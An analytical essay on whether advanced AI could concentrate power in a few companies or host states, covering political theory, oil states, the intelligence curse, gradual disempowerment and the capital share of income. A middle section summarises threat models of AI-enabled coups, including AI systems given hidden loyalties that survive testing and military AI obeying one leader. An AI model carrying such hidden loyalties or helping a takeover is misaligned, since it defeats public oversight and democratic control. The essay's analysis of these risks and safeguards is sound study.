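# Advanced AI, the concentration of power, and national sovereignty

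## The claim and the terms it needs

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence is the prospect that a few companies or governments could gain control of most of what the world produces, and the political decisions that depend on it, because they control the most capable AI systems. It differs from the better-known worry that AI systems might escape human control, because here the systems do what their owners tell them. The problem is who the owners are and whether anyone can stop them.

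The claim is that if machines can do nearly all work, the people who control them will no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers, but everyone else will depend on those people. States have depended on the work, taxes and military service of the people inside their borders. If a handful of owners held what everybody needs, governments and the borders between them would matter less. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025), written for the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is a good short statement of the first half of this claim. It describes an outcome in which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Hadshar thinks this is likely enough to be very worrying but far from certain, and she leaves open whether the winner would be a company or a country.

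### Six premises and two conclusions

The claim bundles together several statements, any of which could fail while the others hold.

1. Automation ends the need for many people's cooperation. AI systems and machines make goods and services with little or no human labour (*automated production*), and they can also do the work of officials, police and soldiers.
2. The income from automated production goes to the owners of AI and of related assets such as chips and data centres, and much less of it goes to workers.
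3. Few suppliers exist, and this lasts. A *supplier* is a company that provides an AI model, or the chips or computing service it needs, and can decide who gets it.
4. A lead can grow until the leader outweighs everyone else put together.
5. Suppliers can withhold what others need.
6. States cannot command the suppliers. This has to include the *host state*, the one whose law and police reach a supplier's headquarters, staff and main facilities.

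People draw two conclusions from this list. One is that AI companies grow stronger than states. The other is that one or two host states, in practice the United States and perhaps China, grow stronger than all other states. Most of those other states are *dependent states*, meaning that they use the best AI but host no company that develops it. The two conclusions depend on the premises in different ways.

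| Premise | Companies over states | Host states over other states |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cooperation no longer needed | Required. A company that still needs a large workforce depends on people whom a state can tax, protect and call up | Required in part. A dependent state whose workers are still in demand has something to bargain with |
| 2. Income to owners | Required, and the owners must keep it after tax | Required only in that the income arises where the host state can tax it |
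| 3. Few suppliers | Required | Many suppliers would do, if all of them sat in the same one or two states |
| 4. A growing lead | Either this or premise 5 | Either this or premise 5 |
| 5. Withholding | Either this or premise 4 | Either this or premise 4 |
| 6. States cannot command suppliers | Required | Must be false for the host state |

Premises 4 and 5 are alternatives because they describe different ways of winning. One is to outgrow the rest of the world, after which the leader can do without it. The other is to threaten to cut customers off, which gives a supplier power over them only while they depend on what it supplies.

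Premise 6 separates the first conclusion from the second. If Washington can order an American supplier to stop serving a country, then Washington also has whatever power the supplier has over that country, and the second conclusion follows from the first. A dependent state cannot give orders to a foreign company, but that is a separate and much less surprising fact, which belongs under premise 5. Doubting premise 6 is therefore not, by itself, a reason to expect power to stay spread out among states.

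The first conclusion can be less likely than not even if each premise is plausible. Suppose someone gives each of the six premises an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that at least one of premises 4 and 5 holds is then 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, and the chance of the first conclusion is 0.8⁴ × 0.96, or about 39 percent. The premises are surely not independent (a runaway lead would itself keep suppliers few), so that person's estimate should probably be somewhat higher.

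Premise 1 can also be partly true, and forecasts of when it might become true depend heavily on how it is worded. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of published AI researchers whose combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that all human labour would be automated by 2116. The survey predates the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, so neither date is very reliable, but the 69-year gap between them is a reason to distinguish AI being able to do all work from people no longer being needed for it.

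The two conclusions can also come true one after the other. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex secures three of the council's nine seats and supplies the systems it runs on. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and the executives are strong enough to seize the council if they wish. The order of events is coherent: the host state overtakes other states first, and the companies then overtake the host state from inside.

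### The AI supply chain

The suppliers belong to a longer sequence of firms, the *AI supply chain*. It begins with makers of chipmaking equipment such as ASML, in the Netherlands, whose machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses such machines to make chips designed by Nvidia and others. Companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google install those chips in data centres, supply the electricity and cooling, and rent out the processing capacity, or *compute*, as a cloud service. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use compute first to train a model, which means adjusting its many internal numbers, or parameters, using large amounts of data, and then to run it whenever a customer sends a request. Most *frontier models*, the most capable ones at a given date, stay on machines that the developer owns or rents, so customers receive answers but not the model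 itself. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model* and run them without the developer's permission, though serving millions of users this way still takes chips and data centres. Any stage can become a *chokepoint*, which others cannot easily bypass, so whoever controls it can cut them off. Market shares differ considerably between stages.

### Power to do things and power over people

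Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "power", which has two senses. The political theorist Lukes (2012) begins with the broad sense, the capacity to bring about significant effects. In the narrower sense, one person has power over another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Max Weber defined this as the likelihood that someone can carry out his will despite resistance. For Robert Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do. Lukes speaks of power *over* people when the effects harm their interests.

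Premises 1, 2 and 4 are mainly about "power to", the ability to do things such as produce, earn and grow, while premises 5 and 6 are about "power over" others. The step from one to the other needs its own argument. A company whose AI doubled the world's output of medicines would have enormous power to do things, but it would have power over a particular government only if that government needed the medicines, could not get them elsewhere and had no leverage over the company in return. Philosophers disagree about how closely the two senses are related. Some, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treat power over people as one capacity among others, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg consider the two to be different concepts. On either view, a count of factories or data centres does not measure power over others.

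Lukes has also argued that power is a capacity its holder may never use, which matters for premise 5. A supplier that could cut off a country has power over it even if the supply never stops, because ministers who know of the possibility may adjust their policies in advance.

The sociologist Domhoff, in *Basics of Studying Power*, makes a related distinction between collective power, a group's capacity to reach its common goals, and distributive power, which concerns who has power over whom. He thinks collective power comes first, because a group that produces nothing has nothing worth fighting over. According to Domhoff (2012), early human groups had collective power based on cooperation, and distributive power became the main issue only with permanent hierarchies at the dawn of civilisation, when ordinary members lost the ability to replace their leaders. He counts cooperation and morale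 among the ingredients of collective power, along with organisation and technology. The novelty in premise 1 is that automated production would produce the results of collective power with far less cooperation.

### Four sources of power

Power over people also comes from different sources. Mann distinguishes four in *The sources of social power*, and Domhoff sets them out in *The Four Networks Theory of Power*. Ideological power comes from organisations that supply meaning, norms and ritual, with the Catholic Church as the main historical example. Economic power comes from organising the extraction, making, distribution and consumption of goods. Military power is organised physical violence. Political power, in Mann's usage, is regulating a territory by making rules and settling disputes inside it.

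Holders of one kind of power can turn it into another. As European trade grew in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, merchants needed protection from bandits and petty rulers, and they began to want wars that would open new markets. So they lent kings money to raise larger armies. Economic power became military power, which then enlarged the territory where merchants could trade.

Mann separates military power from political power, although many theorists treat armies as simply part of the state. He does so partly because most states in history did not control all the armed forces on their own territory, and partly because an army that does answer to the state can overthrow it. The distinction is also useful for AI, because an AI company today has economic power on a large scale and perhaps some ideological power, through what its systems tell hundreds of millions of people, but it has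 no army and regulates no territory. To rise above states, it would have to convert its wealth into the kinds of power it lacks, or make those kinds irrelevant. A host state already has courts, police and armed forces and needs only economic power, so by this reasoning the second conclusion would require less change than the first.

Mann also denies that any one source of power is basic, which counts against the assumption that control of production brings the other kinds of power with it. Domhoff contrasts medieval Europe, where weak states let merchants build independent institutions, with China, where surpluses and trade were large but remained under state control. The contrast greatly simplifies two thousand years of Chinese history, but it illustrates that merchants can be rich without being powerful.

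### Concentration, and how it differs from inequality

Power is concentrated when only a few independent actors must agree before someone can carry out a large decision, such as starting a war, changing the tax system or cutting a country off from AI. Two actors count as independent only if no third party can command them both. Agreement includes standing aside. 80,000 Hours mentions that sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, but the coup also needed the rest of the army to stay in barracks, so the sixty were not the only people whose agreement it required.

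Large undertakings have so far needed the agreement of many people. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Workers in such an organisation can stop it by refusing together, though no single worker can. If AI systems did the work, fewer people would have to agree, even if no law changed and nobody grew richer.

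Inequality of wealth is different from concentration of power. A head of state on an ordinary official's salary can sometimes declare war, which none of the world's three richest men can do with around $1 trillion between them. Under advanced AI, power might also be concentrated while wealth is widely shared. If pension funds owned most of the shares in AI companies, the income would reach millions of households while a few executives still decided who got access. Domhoff treats wealth as a sign of power, and he has some evidence for this. In one study of Western democracies that he cites, incomes were more equal where voters had elected more social democrats to the legislature. But he insists that wealth and power are distinct, and he rates who starts, changes or vetoes decisions as the indicator closest to power itself. It is also the hardest indicator to use, because part of any decision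 may stay hidden and participants misremember or inflate their own roles.

The philosopher Iris Marion Young objected to this whole way of looking at domination. She argued that power is a relation between people, not a substance that some hold more of, and that in modern industrial societies domination can continue even when power is widely dispersed. Counting the actors who must agree answers the first part of her objection, since the count is based on what people can do to one another's plans. It does not answer the second, because a high count rules out only one kind of danger, and a country with many independent centres of power may still treat some of its people badly.

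### The starting point

Output is easier to measure than agreement, and by output the world is still far from either conclusion. According to 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than about a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1 percent.

Newer figures change little. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world output in 2025 at $118.2 trillion at market exchange rates. The United States accounts for about $30.8 trillion of that, or 26 percent. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in poorer countries, the world total is $210.3 trillion and the American share drops below 15 percent, so even the baseline depends on the measure used. Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, including chips, while purchasing power parity is the better guide to what it can make and do at home.

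Fortune (2026) ranks Amazon first among companies by revenue, with more than $700 billion in 2025. That is about 0.6 percent of world output, but the comparison overstates Amazon's share because revenue includes what a company pays other firms, while national output counts only the value added at each step. The price of one AI chip can be counted in TSMC's revenue, in Nvidia's and again in a cloud company's. Profit avoids most of this double counting. The seven American technology companies known as the Magnificent Seven together made $608 billion in profit, or half a percent of world output.

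Size is also a poor guide to which companies occupy a chokepoint. In the same Fortune ranking, Nvidia is 28th, TSMC is 82nd, and ASML, which made the list for the first time, is 453rd. A company can be small next to Amazon and still make something the whole AI industry needs, so premise 5 does not depend on premise 4.

Premise 4, though, depends on size, and the starting size differs greatly between the two conclusions. To equal the rest of the world combined, the United States would have to grow about 2.8 times relative to it, or one and a half doublings. Amazon would have to grow more than 160 times, or over seven doublings, even if its size is measured generously, by revenue.

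## Why rulers have needed their people, and what automation changes

Premise 1 is that automation ends the need for many people's cooperation. The political consequences depend on why rulers ever gave ordinary people a say. Political scientists have several explanations: rulers needed money and recruits, safety from revolt, or the loyalty of the people who keep a government in office. Automation would affect each of these needs differently, and it might even make the public more dangerous to its rulers for a time.

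### Taxes and recruits

The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), traced much of Europe's representative government to war. To fight, a king needed money, food and men, which his subjects had and could hide. Taking them by force, household by household, was slow and provoked rebellions. Bargaining with an assembly that could deliver the taxes was usually easier, and the assembly asked for something in return, such as regular meetings or limits on later levies. When states replaced hired soldiers with armies drawn from the whole population, they had to bargain with far more people. Even today, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out, most tax collection works only because people comply without constant coercion.

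The timing of voting reforms fits this account. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws date from around major wars, as von Knebel reports in *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), a review of research on why democracies arise and last. This evidence is only suggestive, because major wars also discredit governments, which could also explain the reforms. Von Knebel describes a similar argument about work, in which mass schooling began to appeal to people in power by the late nineteenth century because American and British employers depended on educated workers. But he notes that schooling took decades to bring returns and everyone shared the gains, so no single factory owner had much reason to support it.

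Tilly offers a more direct comparison in the many twentieth-century states that received weapons and money from foreign patrons. Their governments had less need to bargain with their own people and often ended up with armies that civilians could barely restrain. A government with income from automated production, and with machines that could fight for it, would be in a similar position. On Tilly's account, it would have little reason to grant new rights. Whether it would take back old ones is less clear, since his account is mainly about how people acquired them, and taking rights away has drawbacks of its own.

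### The fear of revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer people the vote because they feared revolution. Handouts might have calmed people for less money, but in their account, people knew that the government could cancel its promises once the crowd went home and the threat passed. The vote was a more believable promise because it gave them a lasting say over taxes and spending. Earl Grey, the prime minister who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, reportedly said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

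*Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) gives a simple version of the model. Let θ be the rich minority's share of national income, and μ the share of the economy that a revolution would destroy. Without a revolution, the majority receives 1 − θ. After one, it takes everything that is left, 1 − μ. The majority therefore gains from a revolution when θ is greater than μ.

This comparison doesn't depend on whether people have jobs. If automated production moves income from workers to owners, θ rises and the majority has more to gain from revolt. But automation could also lower the chance that a revolt succeeds. If that chance is p, and a failed revolt leaves the majority with nothing, revolt is worthwhile only if p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ. If the rich receive 40 percent of income and a revolution would destroy 30 percent of the economy, people need an 86 percent chance of success before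 revolt is worth the risk. If the rich receive 90 percent, a 14 percent chance is enough. Automated surveillance and policing might push the chance down to 5 percent, and then revolt would not be worthwhile unless the majority's share of income fell below 3.5 percent. By this reasoning, automating the police and the army matters much more than automating ordinary work.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main reason for democracy, noting that countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more democratic. Libyans had 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, but it still took NATO air power to bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi. But gun ownership is a poor test of the theory, since a general strike or a crowd in the capital can threaten a government without many guns. Defenders of the theory also reply that even a revolt that would fail can worry a ruler if putting it down would take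 a lot of resources. Von Knebel gives more weight to rulers' need for mass armies. Under either explanation, the public's leverage comes partly from the use of force, which machines might take over.

### The people a ruler must keep content

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow offer a more general theory in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with some formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs. The size of that coalition largely determines how a government spends its money. A ruler with $1 billion who needs 1,000 supporters can give each $1 million. A ruler who needs 10 million supporters could give each only $100, so does better to spend the money on roads, schools and courts that benefit them all. Members of a small coalition also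 tend to be loyal if the selectorate is large, because they know how easily a new leader could replace them.

In a dictatorship, the winning coalition consists largely of generals, police chiefs and senior officials, with the forces and offices they control. If machines did their work, the ruler could drop many of them and keep the money spent on them. In a democracy, however, electoral rules determine the size of the coalition, so a candidate who needs half the votes would still need them even if no voter had a job. Selectorate theory is therefore more favourable to existing institutions than Tilly's theory, but it does not explain who would stop a government from changing the electoral rules once it no longer depended on voters for anything else.

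### What oil states show

A *rentier state* relies on income from a resource or on foreign payments, so it needs little tax from its people. Oil exporters are the best-studied examples, and the closest historical case of governments that can fund themselves without most of their citizens' work.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and the earlier type of regime. On a democracy scale from 0 to 10, a country that relied on oil exports as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Ross found some evidence for three mechanisms. Oil governments can keep taxes low and buy support, they can spend more on internal security, and their people move more slowly into the educated and specialised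 work that tends to make them politically demanding. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he estimated that oil states were 50 percent more likely than other states to be autocratic.

These comparisons are between countries that differ in many ways besides oil. A badly governed country may develop few other industries, so that oil dominates its exports because of its bad government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made this objection in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed each country over time, using records from as early as 1800 that covered many countries before they had any oil. Ross had in effect asked whether oil countries are less democratic than others, while Haber and Menaldo tested whether a given country became less democratic than it would otherwise have been as it came to rely on resources. They found no such effect, and in many of their tests resource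 income was associated with slightly more democracy.

Haber and Menaldo's method controls for permanent differences between countries, such as geography or colonial past, but it treats two centuries as if oil had worked in the same way throughout. Jørgen Andersen and Ross reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered democracy since about 1980. The likely reason is that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments gained control of them in the 1970s. This explanation is plausible, though Andersen and Ross found it only after the contrary result had appeared. If it is right, data centres on a state's territory will not make it a rentier state unless its government receives the income.

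Oil also seems to affect dictatorships and democracies differently. Masi and Ricciuti (2019), cited in Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already quite democratic did not. The evidence as a whole probably supports the view that resource income helps autocrats stay in power but is much less likely to destroy a working democracy.

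Rentier states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s on. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by threats to the ruler. Sultan Qaboos of Oman came to power during a left-wing rebellion and had reason to buy popularity, while the president of Equatorial Guinea could safely keep the money within a small circle. The Omanis' better treatment can therefore be explained by their ability to cause trouble, but not by their usefulness as taxpayers.

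Norway challenges the view that resource income corrupts governments. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and the country ranks second in the world on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. But when Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an active press. The economist Steinar Holden, who has advised its finance ministry, doubts that other countries can easily copy it. Norway is also only a partial rentier state, since oil provides about 30 percent of government revenue and most Norwegians work and pay tax.

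Botswana is harder to explain away, since it was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966 and prospectors found large diamond deposits the following year. It has held competitive elections since independence, and its government spent much of the diamond money on schools, clinics and roads. The same party won every election for 58 years, so nobody could be sure what it would do if it lost. When it lost in 2024, it handed over power peacefully. That is good evidence for Botswana's institutions, although the defeat came during a slump in the diamond trade, when the government had less money to spend on its supporters.

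All these governments still needed human soldiers, police and officials, whom oil money could pay but not replace. The record of oil states is therefore evidence about what happens when rulers stop needing taxes, but it provides little evidence about the rest of premise 1.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine base their argument on the rentier comparison. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. A government that taxes its citizens' incomes gains from good schools, fair courts and reliable roads because these make citizens more productive. A company that needs skilled staff gives them high salaries and free meals for similar reasons. Once AI can do the work more cheaply, spending on people will no longer bring a return, and governments and companies will put the money into AI, energy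 and land instead. They call this the intelligence curse.

Drago and Laine dispute the common expectation that some jobs, such as teaching, will survive because customers will always prefer a human being. Parents may well want human teachers, they argue, but a government with no use for educated workers has no economic reason to pay for the school. They also suggest checking whether the curse is arriving by tracking how much government revenue comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022. If governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies as much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil, which provides 75 percent of its revenue, their incentives would probably have changed as well. This share is a useful indicator, but Norway, which gets 30 percent of its revenue from oil, shows that the source of revenue alone does not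 determine what a government does.

Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. Oil runs out, so its owners have a reason to build up other industries and therefore to educate people. AI does not run out, and it could also replace the workers, officials and soldiers on whom oil states still rely. To show that technology can move power in both directions, they borrow an example from a study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, which let a small class of chariot-riding warriors dominate. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many ordinary men, and power spread out again.

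Haber and Menaldo's findings are the strongest published challenge to this argument, although their article predates it by more than a decade. If resource income did not make countries more autocratic over the long run, the comparison is much weaker. Andersen and Ross's reply partly supports the comparison, but mostly for countries that were already autocracies. Drago and Laine also cite the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has $24 trillion of untapped minerals while most of its people live in extreme poverty. This example is weak because minerals in the ground give a government no income, and the World Bank, in the description they quote, attributes the poverty to conflict, instability and authoritarian rule.

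Oman is another problem, because its government had little economic need for its people and still looked after them. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler who gives in to threats can later return to repression, and that advanced surveillance and autonomous drones would make future revolts easier to detect and defeat. They may be right, but the argument then depends more on automated force than on lost jobs, much as it did in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. A commenter on the online version of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that AI able to run a whole economy would be dangerous in itself, and that people would probably lose control of it before unemployment became the main problem. This objection is about which danger comes first, and it doesn't affect the argument about incentives if the systems stay under their owners' control.

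Drago and Laine do not think the outcome is inevitable. They want AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and in the longer run AI that answers to individual users. They also think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even the owners might lose control. They distinguish two ways people keep large institutions working in their interest. People do this deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. They also do it without intending to, because governments and companies cannot function without human workers and so have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think the second way may well be more important, and that we overlook it because every society so far has had it.

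This protection can disappear without anyone seizing power. Companies that let AI systems make decisions outcompete those that wait for human approval. Governments adopt AI because rival states do, and because machines are cheaper than officials and do not form factions. Politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Elections continue, but voters and politicians understand less and less of what the government does. AI also produces more of the news and entertainment that shape people's opinions, which makes resistance harder to organise.

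The usual remedy for lost wages is to tax AI companies and give the money to the public. Kulveit and colleagues point out that citizens have some leverage over a government that depends on taxes from their work, but the government would have leverage over them if they depended on its payments instead. Redistribution might work very well for decades, but it would depend on the government's continued goodwill. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

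*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, makes the most detailed objection. It accepts that most people could lose influence but argues that there is no good reason why everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest for them. If AI systems somehow earned money for themselves, governments could tax it. A few dozen people lead the main AI companies and the US and Chinese governments. With truthful and obedient AI advisers, they would see that they were losing control, and they are few enough to agree on a way to stop it. The notes offer a guess that disempowerment of all humans, with AI systems that reliably do what they are told, is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power among some humans.

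One possible reply is that formal ownership does not guarantee control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king does not decide how much it collects or what happens to the money. The owners of an automated economy might likewise keep their titles while AI systems and institutions make the decisions. But English kings knew they were losing power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, its leaders replaced James II in 1688, and later monarchs gave way knowing that they might lose the throne or their lives if they resisted. The objection that owners would keep control is therefore fairly strong for the people at the top. It is no reassurance for anyone else, because power would still be concentrated if a few dozen people kept control.

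In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects more broadly that in gradual scenarios such as this one, every effect reinforces the others and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Historically, people have reacted to new technologies before their full effects arrived, by forming movements, changing laws and sometimes fighting. Jedlička expects the anticipation of advanced AI to cause major conflict, possibly before AI itself transforms the economy. He is right that Kulveit and colleagues describe resistance mainly as something that competition defeats. But the opposition could still lose, and a government that faced large protests would have another reason to automate its police.

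### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Force and administration are therefore central to premise 1. Governments have always had to keep their security forces reasonably content, because those forces can overthrow a government or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse an order, delay it or tell a journalist about it.

Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups, argues that a coup is a coordination problem, rather than the battle or vote among soldiers that many people picture. Most officers want above all to avoid fighting their comrades and ending up on the losing side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A coup succeeds when enough of them believe that it has already succeeded, and it collapses when they expect it to fail. Senior commanders succeed more often than junior officers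 because others more readily believe that they will win. In a long-established democracy, almost every officer expects a coup to fail, so almost nobody joins one, even among officers who dislike the government.

Machines do not form expectations about their comrades in this way, and they follow whatever chain of command their makers and operators have given them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar analyse the consequences in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI well beyond today's, which would surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy and could control robots able to replace soldiers. They identify three risk factors.

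The most direct risk is an AI workforce that obeys one leader. During a period of international tension, a head of state might insist that military systems follow the commander-in-chief, without anyone settling in advance what the systems should do if his orders are illegal. People inside an AI company could also give systems a hidden loyalty that survives testing and spreads to later systems, including those that governments buy. The third risk is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials keep the most capable systems for themselves and gain an unmatched advantage in planning, persuasion and military technology. Each risk makes the others worse. For instance, an executive with exclusive access would find it easier to conceal a hidden loyalty.

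The same analysis supports both versions of the wider claim. A president who took over an automated army would strengthen the host state's government against everyone else in the country. A company executive whose systems secretly ran that army would raise the company above the state, without the long process of converting wealth into military power that Mann's account implies. Forethought thinks leaders within AI projects are the most worrying source of hidden loyalties. It also warns that if one country became far stronger than the rest, whoever seized power there might be able to dominate the world.

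The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the check that human refusal used to provide. Developers would train AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with a coup, and independent groups would audit the systems for hidden loyalties. Companies would share their most capable systems with several outside parties so that no small group had sole use of them. Governments would buy military AI from more than one provider and make sure that no single person could direct enough of it to take over. Legislatures would need their own technical staff to supervise these measures. Davidson and his co-authors believe that such measures could make the risk very low, but they concede that a determined leader might remove many of them on the way to seizing power.

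Military AI systems that reliably refused illegal orders could also be safer than people in one respect, because a plotter could not win them over by seeming likely to succeed, as he can with nervous officers. A fully automated army might therefore make coups either much easier or almost impossible, depending on its instructions, who can change them and whether anyone outside the government can check them. Testers already find it hard to verify how a complex AI system will behave in an unusual situation, so making coups almost impossible would require technical progress as well as good laws.

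### Votes and law without economic leverage

A reader might object that all these theories give too little credit to institutions. People in democracies keep their rights without having to prove every year that they are useful. Few retired people work, for example, and none expects to be called up for military service, yet their votes count as much as anyone's and governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care. Norway's experience and Masi and Ricciuti's findings suggest that an established democracy can receive a large income from outside the labour market without turning on its citizens.

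Retired people keep their rights, which is a good objection to any claim that rights disappear as soon as people stop being useful. But retirees are a minority in societies where most adults work. They paid taxes for decades, their working children care what happens to them, and today's workers expect to retire too. Nobody knows whether the same arrangements would last if the entire population were in the retirees' position.

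Institutions also fail in countries where people's work is still essential. Von Knebel cites data showing that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023, and a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies that start on this path avoid a breakdown. People's economic usefulness is evidently not enough to protect a democracy. Losing it would probably still matter, because democracies already seem fragile and it is one of several things that support them.

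Success in competition with other states has also helped sustain democracy. Democracies have tended to win their wars, partly because they choose them more carefully. Von Knebel reports an estimate that becoming a democracy raises income per person by about 20 percent. If these advantages come from educated citizens who work hard, invent things and tell the government when it is wrong, AI could give an autocrat many of the same advantages without relying on such citizens. Von Knebel worries in particular that AI would help autocrats process information and make decisions, which have been among their main weaknesses.

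The political scientist Carles Boix, whose work von Knebel summarises, argues that wealthy people accept democracy more easily when they can move their assets abroad, because voters are then less likely to tax them heavily. Owners of oil wells cannot move them, so they have more to fear from elections. AI companies are somewhere in between, because their data centres are about as hard to move as oil wells, but they can copy their models to another country. If Boix is right, their owners' attitude to democracy will depend partly on whether the data centres or the models earn more of the money.

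Finally, laws need somebody to carry them out. A court can order a defeated president to leave office, but it relies on police, soldiers and officials to enforce the order. Today these are people who can choose to follow the court, but automation might replace them with systems that follow the president. Voters can therefore best protect themselves while most soldiers and officials are still human, because a legislature can then set rules for automated forces and expect people to enforce them. Forethought likewise argues that safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup.

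International competition makes such rules harder to keep. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up part of the economic benefit of AI to preserve human control, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least say. A government that keeps human officers in its army may likewise fear that a rival's machines will react faster. However, few countries are at the frontier, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to sustain than among dozens of states. Under an agreement to keep automated armies under legal control, each side would still need a way to check the other's software, which governments are unlikely to allow readily.

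## Who would own automated production and collect its income

Premise 2 is that most of the income from automated production would go to the owners of AI and related assets rather than to workers. Workers in rich countries have long received around 60 percent of national income. The rest is the *capital share*, which goes to the owners of machines, buildings, land and companies. For the premise to hold, this share would have to rise a great deal. For AI companies to become stronger than states, they would also have to keep much of that income, which they could lose to their customers, one another, or the owners of chips and power stations.

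### How substitution decides the split

Owning more machines does not necessarily bring more income, because things get cheaper as they become plentiful. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, 2025) gives the example of a few people who own all the oases in a desert and live well by selling water. If they keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price falls so far that together they earn less than before, even though they sell more water.

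Whether this happens to the owners of machines depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, written σ (sigma), which measures how readily firms swap one for the other. Suppose wages rise 10 percent relative to the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 20 percent more equipment per worker, σ is 2, to use an example from Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*. In an economy where σ is constant,

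capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ−1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L is the amount of labour and c is a constant that depends on technology. The exponent is positive if σ is above 1, so more capital per worker raises the capital share. If σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and more capital lowers it.

Say that capital starts with 40 percent of income, so that the ratio is 40/60, and capital per worker then rises tenfold.

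| σ | Return on each unit of capital, relative to wages | Capital income ÷ labour income | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Falls to about a third | 2.1 | 68 percent |
| 1 | Falls to a tenth | 0.67 | 40 percent |
| 0.5 | Falls to a hundredth | 0.067 | 6 percent |

Wages can rise even as workers' share of income falls. When σ is 2 in this example, output per worker rises to about 3.5 times its starting level and wages rise by about 86 percent, while the workers' share falls from 60 to 32 percent. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models an economy with both ordinary capital and AI. In that model, more AI reduces the workers' share once σ between AI and labour passes 1, but reduces wages only once σ passes about 3. Pay in a country could therefore rise for years while a growing share of income goes to owners.

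### Why past estimates say little about full automation

Most economists who have measured σ put it below 1. Trammell and Patel rely on a review by Michael Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which puts the long-run figure for the whole US economy between about 0.45 and 0.87. The best-known exception is an estimate of about 1.25 by Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman. Economists also disagree about what has happened to the capital share. It has recently reached 44 percent in American business outside farming, but *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites Matthew Rognlie's warning that much of the measured rise comes from housing and firms' higher mark-ups, not productive machinery.

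Taken literally, a σ of 0.5 or 0.8 implies that a large increase in AI would reduce its owners' share of income, but all these estimates come from economies in which machines still needed people at some stage of production. Trammell told Patel in a June 2026 podcast interview that nothing has yet been automated at every stage. In American computers and electronics, capital receives only about half of the income once the production of the parts, and of the machines that made them, is included. Full automation would remove people from the whole chain, and no historical data show what σ would then be.

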